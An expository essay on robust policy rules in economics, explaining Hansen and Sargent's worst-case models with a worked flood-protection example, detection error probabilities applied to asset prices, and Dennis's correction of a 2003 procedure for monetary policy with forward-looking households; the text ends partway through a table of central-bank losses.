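# Inspecting the worst-case model behind robust economic and climate policy

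## Robust policy rules and the worst-case model

A central bank uses a model to forecast inflation before it sets an interest rate, and a government that taxes carbon uses one to forecast the damage from warming. The people who use these models know they are simplifications. A robust policy rule is a way of making such decisions that performs acceptably even when the model is wrong to some degree. Control engineers developed the mathematics, and since the 1990s the economists Lars Peter Hansen, of the University of Chicago, and Thomas Sargent, of New York University, have adapted it to economics.

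To find a robust rule, the policymaker imagines an adversary who replaces the model with a more pessimistic one, and looks for the rule that holds up best. Under certain conditions, this is the same rule that a person with no doubts would choose if they believed one particular pessimistic model, called the worst-case model. A government that adopts a robust rule acts as if its worst-case model were true, whether or not anyone has examined it. Hansen, Sargent and others think someone should compute that model, show it, and ask whether a sensible person could believe it.

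### Planning against an imagined adversary

The textbook way to decide under uncertainty is to assign a probability to every possibility and minimize the expected loss. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, reports the standard objection that policymakers who do not understand the economy well enough to model it can hardly know the exact probability that each candidate model is right. By 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald had offered an alternative that requires no probabilities. His minimax rule picks the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest.

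Barlevy illustrates the rule with a puzzle about a hiker. The hiker walks one mile into a forest, at right angles to a straight road, takes a nap, and wakes not knowing which way the road is. Walking a mile in any direction and then around the circle of that radius reaches the road after at most 1 + 2π miles, about 7.28. A better path, which Isbell found in 1957, cuts the maximum to about 6.40. Many mathematicians accept that path as the solution, partly because the setup of the puzzle determines the possibilities to consider, since the road must touch the circle somewhere.

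Economic policy has no such list, so economists start from a baseline model (also called the approximating or reference model), which is the probability model that the policymaker uses but does not fully trust. They then let the adversary depart from it. Unlimited departures would be useless because the worst imaginable model is always a catastrophe, so economists need a way to measure how far the adversary departs from the baseline and a penalty for doing so.

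Relative entropy measures how far an alternative model is from the baseline. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each possible observation's probability under the alternative to its probability under the baseline, then average these logarithms as if the alternative were true. Relative entropy is zero when the two models agree, and it is larger when data would tell them apart faster. The adversary incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of relative entropy. A small θ therefore leaves the adversary freer to choose pessimistic models, which represents a great fear of error, while an infinite θ gives the ordinary planner who trusts the baseline.

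A planner can use a worst-case model without believing that nature is hostile. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004; published version 2006) describes the adversary's malevolence as the planner's "tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules". An engineer who loads a bridge until it cracks has a similar purpose.

For example, suppose a town by a river has a 10% chance of a flood this year under its baseline model. With costs in millions, a flood costs the unprotected town 2. The council can protect a share a of the town at a cost of a²/2, which reduces the flood loss to 2(1 − a). If the council believes the flood probability is q, it minimizes 2q(1 − a) + a²/2 by choosing a = 2q. At the baseline, it protects 0.20 of the town. Now suppose the council doubts the 10%, and set θ = 1.

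### How the adversary changes the probabilities

Suppose outcome i has baseline probability pᵢ and brings a loss Lᵢ. The adversary picks new probabilities qᵢ, which must sum to one, to make this as large as possible:

Σ qᵢLᵢ − θ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The sum on the left is the expected loss under the new probabilities, and the sum on the right is their relative entropy. At the adversary's optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one outcome to another must gain nothing, so the quantity Lᵢ − θ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) has to be equal across outcomes. Call the common value k. Then log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = (Lᵢ − k)/θ, and the k that makes the probabilities sum to one yields

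qᵢ = pᵢ exp(Lᵢ/θ) / Σ pⱼ exp(Lⱼ/θ)

The adversary multiplies each baseline probability by exp(loss/θ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the book chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent derive this exponential tilt for gains instead of losses, which only flips the sign in the exponent.

For the town, the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The cost of protection falls due with or without a flood, so only the difference 2(1 − a) matters. If the council protects nothing, the adversary takes the baseline odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by exp(2), about 7.39. Odds of 7.39 to 9 are a probability of 45%. The same calculation for other choices gives:

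| Share protected | Adversary's flood probability | Share an ordinary planner would protect at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 35% | 0.71 |
| 0.48 | 24% | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 14% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.20 |

The adversary's probability of a flood falls as the council raises protection, because the adversary gains less from changing the baseline when a flood does less harm. At full protection, it has no reason to change the baseline at all. Hansen and Sargent regard this as natural, since which model is most harmful should depend on the council's plan.

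The council knows how the adversary will respond to each share, and it picks the share with the lowest expected loss minus penalty. That share is about 0.48, and the adversary's response to it is a flood probability of 24%. A planner who was certain that the probability was 24% would also protect 0.48. In every other row of the table, a planner who believed the adversary's probability would choose a different share from the one in that row. For example, if the council protects nothing, the adversary picks 45%, which is a fair warning about that choice. But a planner who believed 45% would protect nine-tenths of the town, so that belief could not justify protecting nothing.

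If the baseline is right, the robust plan has an expected loss of 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the baseline plan. If the true flood probability is 24%, the robust plan loses 0.36 and the baseline plan 0.40. The council protects more of the town as θ falls. At θ = 2 it protects 0.35 of the town against a worst-case flood probability of about 18%, and at θ = 0.5 it protects 0.64 against 32%. As θ approaches zero, the council ends up protecting the whole town and the worst-case probability approaches 50%. Complete protection makes the loss the same with or without a flood, and 50% is the lowest flood probability at which an ordinary planner would protect the whole town.

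The tilt can only reweight outcomes that have positive probability in the baseline. If the council's model gives zero probability to the failure of a dam upstream, the adversary cannot raise it, however small θ is, because zero times any number is zero. Hansen and colleagues impose this restriction on purpose because they want alternatives that would be hard to tell from the baseline with a finite run of data. In their continuous-time models, the adversary can therefore shift the average of the shocks but not their volatility. The formula can also break down when losses have no upper limit, because a small enough θ can make the sum in the denominator infinite, so θ has to stay above some floor.

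The policymaker can also replace the penalty on the adversary with a limit, allowing every model whose relative entropy is no higher than some number η and forbidding the rest. In the town example, the worst-case probability of 24% has a relative entropy of about 0.081 from the baseline. If the council sets η at 0.081, the adversary picks 24% against any plan short of full protection, and the council's best reply is 0.48, the same as under the penalty. The adversary's replies to other plans can differ between the two formulations. If the town is unprotected, the adversary picks 45% under the penalty but still picks 24% under the limit. With more than two outcomes, the worst model within the limit usually changes with the plan as well. Hansen and colleagues prove that every solution under a limit is also the solution under a penalty for some θ. To prove the converse, they need a further assumption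 about who moves first.

### When there is a single worst-case model

So far, the council has committed to a plan and the adversary has replied. If the adversary instead moves first, it announces a flood probability and the council adapts its plan to it. Anticipating this, the adversary chooses the probability that maximizes expected loss less the penalty. In the town, the adversary again chooses 24%, the council again protects 0.48, and expected loss less the penalty is again 0.283. Because the order makes no difference, we can call 24% *the* worst-case model. This model and the robust plan are best replies to each other.

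A slight change to the town can make that agreement fail. Suppose flood walls come in one size, so the council must either protect everything, at a cost of 0.5, or do nothing. If the council moves first, it does nothing, the adversary replies with a 45% chance of flood, and the total is 0.494, just under the cost of the wall. But a planner who believed in a 45% chance of flood would expect to lose 0.90 without the wall, and so would build it. If the adversary moves first, it announces 25%, the probability at which an ordinary planner is indifferent between building and not building, and the total is 0.408. Neither probability is both the adversary's best reply to doing nothing and a belief that would justify doing nothing. It would therefore be a mistake to report 45% as the belief behind the council's decision.

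The two orders disagree because the council can choose only nothing or everything. They agree again if it can choose any share in between, or can decide by a lottery whose result the adversary does not see. More generally, minimax theorems show that the maximum and minimum can be swapped without changing the result if the set of choices is suitably convex (any blend of two available choices is also available) and the losses have the right curvature. Hansen and Sargent's chapter relies on a 1952 theorem of this type by Ky Fan. These conditions are sufficient, as are some others, but they do not always hold. Hansen and Sargent concede that the swap cannot always be justified.

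Real policy problems run over many periods, which makes the question of who moves first harder. A central bank repeatedly revises its interest rate, and its imagined adversary can revise the model each time. Economists solve such problems with a Bellman equation, which breaks a long plan into single steps by attaching a value to each state the economy could be in next. In the robust version, each step is a small game between planner and adversary. The Bellman-Isaacs condition requires that, in every state, this game has the same value whichever player moves first. Hansen and colleagues show that if the condition holds, it also makes no difference whether the players commit to everything at the outset or choose as they go, and the robust rule is the best rule for an ordinary planner who believes the adversary's model. Their paper gives three ways to check the condition.

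In such a problem, the adversary shifts the average of the random shocks. The shift is larger where the planner's prospects are more exposed to a shock, and it is inversely proportional to θ. It therefore depends on the state of the economy, which the planner's own actions influence. This seems to conflict with the claim that the planner merely holds a belief, since someone who believes there is a 24% flood risk ordinarily treats it as a fact about the river, which no wall can alter. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) addresses this by having the adversary commit first and respond to a shadow copy of the economy, which the planner takes as given. In equilibrium the copy and the real economy move together, and the resulting policy rule is the same as in the original problem.

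The timing assumptions matter here, and people who use sets of probabilities can get them wrong. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat minimax decisions as a game against a bookie. They trace some familiar anomalies, such as plans that a decision maker later wants to abandon, to a confusion between games that differ in what the bookie knows when choosing.

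### What the adversary is allowed to doubt

So far the council has had one model, which it vaguely distrusts. Hansen and Sargent divide what a policymaker may not know into three parts, and the division affects what there is to inspect. Risk is an unknown outcome with known probabilities. The council accepts the 10% probability but does not know whether the event will happen this year. Ambiguity is uncertainty about how much weight each of several models deserves. One hydrologist says 5%, another 30%, and the council does not know how far to trust either. Misspecification is the possibility that all the models under consideration are flawed in ways nobody has identified. For example, both hydrologists may have relied on a gauge that reads low.

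The same tilt is used for both ambiguity and misspecification. Under ambiguity, it changes the weights on the hydrologists, so the worst case is a list anyone can read, with one weight for the 5% hydrologist and another for the 30% one. Under misspecification, it changes the probabilities of the outcomes themselves and produces a model that no hydrologist has proposed. In their 2023 article, *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent use a separate penalty for each doubt. They also point out that the axioms decision theorists had written to capture Hansen and Sargent's early work on misspecification describe, in the article's terms, doubt about the weights.

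### Good's test

Wald had recommended minimax for people who have no prior probabilities. But a minimax solution implies a prior, the least favorable distribution, under which an ordinary planner would make the same choice. In a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, published as *Rational Decisions* (1952; reprinted 1992), the statistician I. J. Good proposed that the solution is reasonable if and only if that distribution is "reasonable according to your body of beliefs". On this view, a council that chooses to protect 0.48 of the town must also consider whether the 24% is reasonable.

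Hansen and Sargent (2022) open *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* with Good's sentence and treat the check as essential to the analysis. They also admit that their 2007 work, which already contained both kinds of doubt, had not formally applied it. Another reason to find the worst-case prior is to learn whether a rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well under every model and strictly better under some. A rule is admissible if it is the only best choice for some prior, such as the worst-case one. In conference slides, Sargent (2019) gave Good's recommendation and a criticism of Hansen by the economist Christopher Sims as two reasons for wanting admissible rules.

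When decisions are made over time, the test can fail for a reason that has little to do with the policymaker's fears. Suppose one hydrologist puts the chance of a flood at 20% after a wet year and 5% after a dry one, another holds the reverse, and the council thinks one of them is right. An adversary who must pick one hydrologist at the start, or fix the weights on the two, is confined to what the council thinks possible. But the council may not want to keep to the resulting plan, and the usual remedy is to let the adversary choose again each year. The adversary will then pick 20% after both wet and dry years, which neither hydrologist believes and no fixed weighting of the two produces. Hansen and Sargent show that this remedy causes a far worse problem when the concern is misspecification. If the set of models includes everything within a given relative entropy, enlarging it in this way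 lets in almost any model, and the resulting plans are absurdly cautious. This is their main reason for using a penalty instead of a fixed set in dynamic problems.

A harder objection comes mostly from Hansen and Sargent themselves. Their chapter says that the worst-case probabilities deserve inspection but do not represent anyone's confident belief, since they depend on the decision maker's objectives and available choices. In the town example, if the cost of protection is halved to a²/4, the robust council protects 0.69 of the town, and the worst-case probability falls from 24% to 17% even though nobody's opinion of the river has changed. Hansen and colleagues add that a planner who trusted the baseline completely, but had a particular extra aversion to large losses, would choose exactly the same plan. That planner would use the 24% only as a step in the calculation.

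Good's "if and only if" therefore seems too strong for this use. If the worst case is implausible, the council's caution comes from a possibility it does not take seriously, and either θ is too small or the baseline leaves out what the council really fears. A plausible worst case is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a reasonable person could have reached the plan by ordinary means.

Whether 24% is plausible also depends on the town's flood record. If the town has had one flood in ten years, 24% is quite plausible, because a river with that flood risk would produce one flood or none in about a quarter of ten-year stretches. It is much less plausible if the town has had five floods in fifty years, since such a river would have so few only about 1% of the time. Barlevy notes that economists can use the same reasoning to choose θ less arbitrarily, by ruling out worst cases that historical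 data would easily reject. They usually judge this by the detection error probability, the chance that a statistical test on a given amount of data picks the wrong one of two models.

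## Consumption growth and asset prices: testing the worst case against data

To work out a detection error probability for the town, suppose the council gives its flood records to a statistician, who must choose between the 10% baseline and the 24% worst case. The usual method is a likelihood-ratio test, which favors whichever probability makes the recorded floods more likely. With ten years of records, the statistician chooses 24% if there were two or more floods. If the true probability is 10%, the statistician wrongly chooses 24% about 26% of the time. If the true probability is 24%, the statistician wrongly chooses 10% about 27% of the time. The detection error probability is the average of these two error rates, here about 27%. With fifty years of records, it falls to 9%.

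A detection error probability near 50% means that the data barely help to tell the models apart, since a coin toss would also be wrong half the time. A probability near zero means that if the worst case were false, the data would show it.

### Choosing θ from the length of the record

The calculation is simplest for something that grows by a fixed average amount each period plus a random shock. Suppose the shocks follow a normal distribution, and average growth under the worst-case model is lower by w standard deviations of the shock. After T periods, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is also normally distributed. Its variance is w²T, and its mean is w²T/2 in favor of whichever model is true. The test goes wrong when chance pushes the ratio to the other side of zero, which is w√T/2 standard deviations from its mean. The detection error probability is therefore

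Φ(−w√T/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If w is 0.1, the error is 31% after 100 periods and 16% after 400. To spot a difference half as large with the same reliability, the statistician needs four times as much data.

To choose the penalty parameter θ, an economist first picks a tolerable detection error probability, say 10%, and then tries a value of θ. The economist computes the worst-case model for that value and simulates many histories from both models, each as long as the real record. If the test picks the wrong model in fewer than 10% of the histories, the worst case is too easy to detect, and θ should be higher. If the test errs more often, θ can be lower. The growth example needs no simulation, because the formula can be solved for w and then for θ.

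The formula concerns averages because they are hard to estimate. Measuring growth more often improves estimates of how much it fluctuates, but it hardly improves estimates of the average, whose precision depends on how many years the record covers. Switching from 200 quarters to 600 months triples the observations, but both records cover 50 years, so the detection error for a shift in the average is unchanged.

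### What doubt adds to the price of risk

This test matters for asset prices because investors seem to receive a surprisingly large reward for bearing risk. Economists measure the reward as the average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The best combinations of US assets have earned about 0.25 a quarter on this measure. Standard models with plausible risk aversion predict a far smaller figure because total consumption is so smooth, a mismatch known as the equity premium puzzle.

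Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, asked how much of the gap could be explained by doubt about the model. If a bet pays an amount equal to the shock to consumption growth, measured in standard deviations, its average payoff under the baseline is zero. An investor who acts on a worst-case model in which the average shock is −0.1 will accept the bet only if someone pays her about 0.1. To an economist who believes the baseline, she seems to earn an extra 0.1 per standard deviation. Anderson and colleagues call this extra reward the market price of model uncertainty.

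The same 0.1 is the w in the formula for the detection error. The length of the record and the error we are willing to tolerate therefore determine roughly how much of the reward doubt can explain, whatever else is in the model. With 200 quarters of data, Anderson and colleagues found that a price of 0.10 corresponds to a detection error of 24%. The error falls to 7.9% at 0.20, 1.7% at 0.30 and 0.2% at 0.40. By the same formula, an investor whose doubts explained the whole 0.25 would be acting on a model with a detection error of about 4%. Anderson and colleagues judged that prices somewhat below 0.2 come from models that are hard to detect, and concluded that plausible doubts could explain "a substantial fraction, but not all" of the premium.

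Their calculations also show how a worst-case model can help locate a plan's weaknesses. In one of their three examples, households save to keep consumption steady when income fluctuates. Some income shocks fade quickly and others last. The worst-case model leaves the short-lived shocks mostly unchanged and makes the lasting ones last even longer. Savings can cover a bad year but not a permanently lower income, so the plan is most fragile to lasting shocks. Detection errors in this example were similar to those above at low prices and somewhat lower at high ones, with 5.4% in simulations at a price of 0.20.

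Anderson and colleagues also argue that θ should change with the economy. They compared an economy whose growth rate drifts slowly up and down with one where it does not. The same θ produces a larger, more easily detected distortion in the first. Some economists use the same equations but read θ as a measure of the investor's dislike of risk, which should presumably be the same in both economies. If θ represents fear of a wrong model, it makes more sense to adjust it until the worst case is equally hard to detect in each.

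### Doubts or risk aversion

The economist Thomas Tallarini showed in 2000 that a standard model could match both the reward for risk and the low safe interest rate, but every version of it needed a coefficient of risk aversion of about 50 or more. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found coefficients of 50 or 100 in insurance deductibles, in the pay premiums of risky occupations or in the way people invest. In *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) replied that the coefficient might measure doubt about the model instead of risk aversion. An investor with ordinary logarithmic preferences who fears that the model is wrong ranks consumption plans exactly as Tallarini's investor does. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent therefore set the parameter by detection error and ignored experiments on attitudes to gambles.

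QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture with code, reproduces their calculations. The baseline is a random walk in which consumption per person grows by an average of 0.495% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. With a record of 235 quarters, a detection error of 10% allows a w of 0.167. Shocks to a random walk are permanent, so a shock of one standard deviation changes the discounted sum of future log consumption by 0.005/(1 − β). The weight on next quarter relative to this one, β, is 0.995, so the change equals 1. By the tilt formula, w is this change divided by θ, so θ is 5.98. In Tallarini's terms, this investor's risk aversion is 34.

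In the worst-case model, consumption growth is as variable as in the baseline, but its average falls from 1.98% a year to 1.65%. After 59 years, the length of the record, consumption would be about 18% lower than under the baseline. The difference in growth in any one quarter is tiny compared with ordinary fluctuations.

QuantEcon also repeats the exercise for an economy in which consumption returns to a steady trend after each shock, where a detection error of 10% corresponds to a risk aversion of 168. Asset prices in the two economies are still almost identical when the detection error is the same, which is good evidence that detection error is the better scale for comparing the economies. This result does not show whether investors are doubtful or merely very averse to risk, because both explanations imply the same prices.

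The two accounts have different implications for welfare. Lucas estimated that removing all fluctuations in consumption would be worth very little. In QuantEcon's version, the doubtful investor would give up 0.25% of consumption to eliminate ordinary risk, and 8.9% to eliminate both risk and doubt. If Barillas and colleagues are right, a high reward for risk reflects how much people would give up to know the right growth model, not how much they would gain from smoother business cycles.

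### How hard to reject is plausible?

Everything now depends on which detection error counts as acceptable. QuantEcon's parameters and formulas give these results for the random walk:

| Detection error after 235 quarters | Worst-case growth per year | Standard errors below the baseline | How strongly the record favors the baseline | Share of the observed reward for risk explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
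| 20% | 1.76% | 1.7 | 4 to 1 | 45% |
| 10% | 1.65% | 2.6 | 27 to 1 | 68% |
| 5% | 1.55% | 3.3 | 220 to 1 | 87% |
| 3% | 1.49% | 3.8 | 1,200 to 1 | 100% |

The fourth column compares the probability of the actual record under the two models, assuming that recorded growth averaged exactly the baseline rate. This assumption is nearly true because economists estimate the baseline rate from the record.

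A detection error of 10% makes the worst case look more plausible than it is once we have seen the data. It means that a statistician who had not yet seen the data would expect to pick the wrong model one time in ten. The data match the baseline closely, so someone who began by giving the two models equal chances would now give the worst case less than 4%. QuantEcon describes worst-case growth as inside or very near a band of two standard errors when the detection error is between 5% and 20%. This understates how far outside the band it can be, since the edge corresponds to a detection error of 16%, and at 5% the worst case is well outside.

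By the usual statistical standards, the data count against the 10% model, and much more strongly against the model that explains the whole premium. One could reasonably believe in growth of 1.76%, which explains a little under half of the premium. This is closer to the 2003 verdict of "not all" than to Barillas and colleagues' claim that plausible detection errors bring prices close to what the data require.

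The standard errors, however, assume that average growth stayed constant for 59 years and that each quarter's shock was independent of the last. If growth drifts for decades at a time, the record contains far less information about its long-run average, and a pessimistic forecast is harder to reject. An investor may also have reasons for pessimism that are absent from the consumption data, such as a war that nearly happened.

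Detection error can test the model only if the economist picks the threshold before looking at asset prices. An economist who instead lowers the tolerated error until the model matches the prices will always find a match, in this case at about 3%. That figure measures how much doubt the economist must assume for the theory to fit the prices, and it may well be a reason to reject the theory.

Doubt can explain less of the reward for risk as the record gets longer. If the tolerated detection error stays at 10%, doubt could explain about 95% of the reward with 30 years of data, 68% with 59 years, and 38% with 200 years. If investors used this rule, the reward should have been shrinking as the record grew, unless something renewed their doubts. Anderson and colleagues instead have their investor treat doubt as permanent, arguing that she discounts the future and the data that would settle the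 matter would take too long to arrive. That is a sensible reason for her not to wait, but an economist choosing θ must still decide which data to use. Fifty years of American data, a century of it, and the records of twenty countries would all give different values.

A worst case that passes all these tests has only not been rejected. A model in which growth is 2.31% a year is exactly as hard to distinguish from the baseline as one in which it is 1.65%, but nobody proposes planning around the higher rate. The investor acts on the lower rate because she is cautious. A high detection error shows that her caution is not absurd, but it doesn't show that she has any particular reason to expect slow growth.

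The test also rests on simplifications that matter for decisions. It treats the two models as equally likely at the start, counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and requires a choice after a fixed amount of data. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and defend the test as a way to set a bound on how much model error it is reasonable to fear. But when wrongly dismissing the pessimistic model would be far worse than wrongly accepting it, a simple average of the two error rates is hard to justify as a threshold for action.

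### Separating the named models from the unnamed ones

In the work so far, the investor has one baseline model and a vague fear that it is wrong. Her worst case is therefore a single shift in average growth, with no explanation of its source. Hansen and Sargent (2010) gave the investor two models of growth that are hard to tell apart and found that the price of uncertainty rises in bad times. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) showed her ambiguity and her fear of misspecification separately.

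The baseline now includes a slow-moving state of the economy that pushes consumption growth above or below its average of 0.484% a quarter for long periods. Half the effect of a shock to this state remains after about 12 years. The investor considers a family of alternatives with specified equations, which Hansen and Sargent call structured models. They differ in how long shocks to the state last and how strongly consumption responds to the state. She also fears that the whole family is misspecified, and θ limits the unspecified distortion that this fear adds.

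Hansen and Sargent then plot the expected change in the growth state against its current level for the baseline, the worst model within the family, and models that add the unspecified distortion. Within the family, the investor fears that slumps will last longer and booms will fade sooner than the baseline implies. The unspecified distortion lowers the expected change further at every level of growth, and by more when growth is already low. Another graph shows the range of likely consumption at each future date. Under the worst case, this range tilts steadily downward relative to the baseline.

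This makes it possible to trace a price to a particular fear. When growth is low, the unspecified distortion contributes most to the price of uncertainty. When growth is high, the named family contributes much more than at other times, because the investor suspects that the boom is about to end. Ordinary risk contributes very little in either state. Hansen and Sargent set the baseline from macroeconomic data alone, so asset prices could not influence the investor's beliefs.

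To judge whether these worst cases are plausible, they use Chernoff entropy, the rate at which detection errors shrink as data accumulate. If the rate is d per quarter, the detection error after T quarters is roughly ½exp(−Td), and it halves every (log 2)/d quarters, which they call the half-life. They set the size of each distortion in advance and measure it as a typical shift in standard deviations of the quarterly shock, so it is comparable to w. The last column below applies their rate to the 235 quarters that Barillas and colleagues used.

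| Size of shift within the named family | Size of further unspecified shift | Half-life, unspecified part only | Half-life, whole worst case | Approximate error after 235 quarters, whole worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 631 quarters | 289 quarters | 28% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 668 quarters | 198 quarters | 22% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 144 quarters | 84 quarters | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 142 quarters | 60 quarters | 3% |

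Hansen and Sargent conclude that all four worst cases would be hard to detect. But the postwar record is almost four times as long as a half-life of 60 quarters, and the error in the last row is about as low as the one that the investor modeled by Barillas and colleagues would need to explain the whole premium. The worst cases in the first two rows are much easier to defend.

Half-lives also make detection look harder than it is. In the growth example with a w of 0.1, Chernoff entropy is w²/8, which gives a half-life of 555 periods, but under the exact formula the detection error falls from 50% to 25% in only 182 periods. The Chernoff rate describes how errors fall in very long records, and they fall faster at the start. Anderson and colleagues' results show the same gap. For a price of 0.10 and 200 quarters, the Chernoff calculation gives an error of 39%, while the true error is 24%. Hansen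 and Sargent warn that the rate should be interpreted cautiously because the actual decay is not constant. They add in the investor's defense that she has to sort through many models at once, which is harder than choosing between two.

Their relative entropy figures are even less reassuring. In the last row, the shifts of 0.10 and 0.20 combine into an overall distance from the baseline of 0.62, about twice their sum. Hansen and Sargent call this peculiar and attribute it to how they take the averages. They measure the overall distance in the worst-case economy, where growth is usually poor, and the distortions are largest when growth is poor. If the worst case were true, the economy would eventually spend much of its time in conditions that are rare under the baseline.

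The shape of the worst case raises a different problem, which detection errors cannot settle. Long slumps and short booms require the persistence of growth to change with the state of the economy. An investor who believes that persistence is fixed but unknown would not include this model among the possibilities. The council had the same problem with the adversary who switched hydrologists after wet and dry years. Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Structured Uncertainty and Model Misspecification*, address it by including models with time-varying parameters in the family from the start. They also show the range of parameter values that the investor considers possible, with the baseline marked inside it. Good's test then applies, provided the investor actually believes the parameters could vary this way.

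The worst case depends on how the economist defines the family of alternative models. In the version above, every alternative agrees with the baseline when growth is at its average level, so the worst case does too. When Hansen and Sargent relax that restriction, the worst case becomes pessimistic at average growth as well. Under another restriction, the investor fears only that growth will always be lower by a constant amount, much as in the random-walk model. Even if the economist allows the same distance from the baseline in each version, the investor's fears are quite different. To choose between the versions, someone has to look at the worst case in each and judge whether long slumps or permanently slower growth is the more believable danger.

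With one type of capital and logarithmic preferences, the investor in this economy invests the same share of her capital whether or not she doubts the model, and her doubts affect only asset prices. But a central bank that fears its model is wrong will usually set a different interest rate because of that fear, so an implausible worst case could lead it to set a harmful rate.

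## Monetary policy with forward-looking households: a fault the data test missed

Inflation responds to what a central bank promises, because firms set prices and households time their spending partly on what they expect the bank to do. A robust bank must therefore work out how the public will react to its caution. Hansen and Sargent made a mistake in that step in 2003, and Richard Dennis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found it. *Robust Control with Commitment* (Dennis, 2005), published in a journal in 2008, showed that detection error probabilities had not revealed the mistake.

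### A bank that keeps a record of its promises

Dennis used two New Keynesian models, the kind that many central banks use to study interest rates. In the simpler one, households postpone spending when interest rates are high relative to expected inflation. Firms can change their prices only occasionally, so they consider future inflation when they do. Of the model's two shocks, one shifts household spending and the other, a markup shock, pushes up prices directly. In the baseline, 80% of either shock remains after one period. The central bank dislikes swings in inflation, consumption and its interest rate.

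The bank can make binding promises. After a markup shock, it promises to keep policy tight long enough for inflation to fall below its usual level later on. Firms that expect this fall raise their prices less today. Once they have done so, the bank would prefer to break the promise, so the solution has to track its past promises. It does this with two numbers called shadow prices, one for inflation and one for consumption.

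The bank's fear that its model is wrong creates two equilibria that are easy to confuse. In the worst-case equilibrium, the bank's pessimistic model is true. In the approximating equilibrium, the baseline model is true, but the bank still follows its robust policy and the public responds to that policy. Economists need the approximating equilibrium to measure how much caution worsens outcomes when the fear is groundless.

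Dennis set the penalty parameter θ at 38.967, which gives a detection error probability of 10% with 200 observations. The bank then mainly fears that markup shocks last longer than the baseline implies. In this worst case, about 89% of a markup shock carries over to the next period, so it takes nearly six periods to fade by half instead of three. The carryover of spending shocks rises less, from 80% to 84%. Persistent markup shocks are the most damaging because the bank can bring inflation down only by reducing consumption.

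This fear can be stated in a sentence and checked. If an economist had estimated the 80% from 200 observations of the shock, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, so the worst case is about two standard errors away. That is near the edge of what the data allow, but not absurd. *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies* (Giordani and Söderlind, 2004), from which Dennis took his parameter values, found the same fear in the same model. It also reports a warning from the economist Lars Svensson that a model at the edge of the permitted set can determine the whole policy, while a model just outside the set has no influence.

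### The fault

To find the approximating equilibrium, an economist starts from the worst-case equilibrium and removes the errors the bank feared. In *Robust control of forward-looking models*, Hansen and Sargent (2003) correctly removed them from the equations for the shocks, but their procedure could also change the equations for the shadow prices, as if these were physical facts like the shocks. Dennis objected that the shadow prices are part of the bank's policy. The bank does not know that the baseline is true, so it has no reason to make different promises when it is.

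In the simpler model, a markup shock of one unit changes the next period's shadow price for inflation by −0.63 in Dennis's solution and by −0.17 in the 2003 version. With the wrong record of promises, inflation stays too high after the shock and never dips as promised. The bank also seems to raise interest rates more sharply than a bank with no doubts would. In the corrected version it raises them less sharply, so the mistake reversed the practical advice.

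Dennis's second model adds wages that adjust slowly. In this model, the bank mainly fears that changes in technology will last longer than expected. At a detection error probability of 10%, which requires a θ of 4.75, the feared technology process would explode if it ran by itself. It stays stable only because the worst-case model also makes technology depend on the real wage and, slightly, on the bank's promises. Anyone applying Good's test should ask whether they believe in this dependence, which is a much stranger assumption than a slightly more persistent shock.

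The 2003 procedure did much worse in this model, even when the bank had almost no fear. Dennis tried three values of θ, all with detection error probabilities above 49%:

| θ | Interest rate and output after a technology shock, under the 2003 procedure |
|---|---|
| 500 | An unusual spike |
| 380 | Oscillations that die out |
| 356 | Oscillations that grow without limit |

The ordinary equilibrium and the worst-case equilibrium were both stable and free of oscillations.

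### Why the detection error did not change

The formula that Dennis used takes a simulated history, calculates the random shocks each model would need to explain it, and compares the results. The behavior of inflation, interest rates and shadow prices does not affect the result. Because the 2003 procedure handled the shocks correctly, the wrong equilibrium gave the same detection error probability as the right one, and the test could not reveal the mistake.

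A test that used more of the history could have found the problem. The shadow prices have no random shocks of their own, so in each equilibrium the previous period determines them exactly. Under the faulty procedure, a short run of data on the shocks, inflation and consumption would have been enough to distinguish the two equilibria. But even a better test would measure only how easily data can separate two models, so checking whether a policy behaves sensibly still requires plotting what happens under it.

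There was also a simple check that needs no data. A model is not the worst case if the bank's loss is lower when that model is true than when the baseline is true. Dennis pointed out that the unstable equilibrium fails this check.

### Larger shocks as well as longer ones

So far the adversary has shifted only the average of the shocks. Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström (2006), in *Methods for Robust Control*, considered a bank that must choose its policy before it observes the current shocks, as real banks often do because data arrive late. The adversary can then change the variance of the shocks too. The usual detection formula assumes the variance is the same in both models, so they added a term for the difference. Their method also lets economists keep a model's equations in their original form instead of rearranging them, which is error-prone.

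They applied it to a New Keynesian model in which households get used to their past level of consumption. With a detection error probability of 20% over 200 periods, θ is 33.3 if only the averages change and 20.9 if the variances change as well. The bank's losses were:

| What the bank fears | Loss if the worst case is true | Loss if the baseline is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1.444 |
| Wrong averages | 2.255 | 2.147 |
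| Wrong averages and variances | 1.776 | 1.475 |

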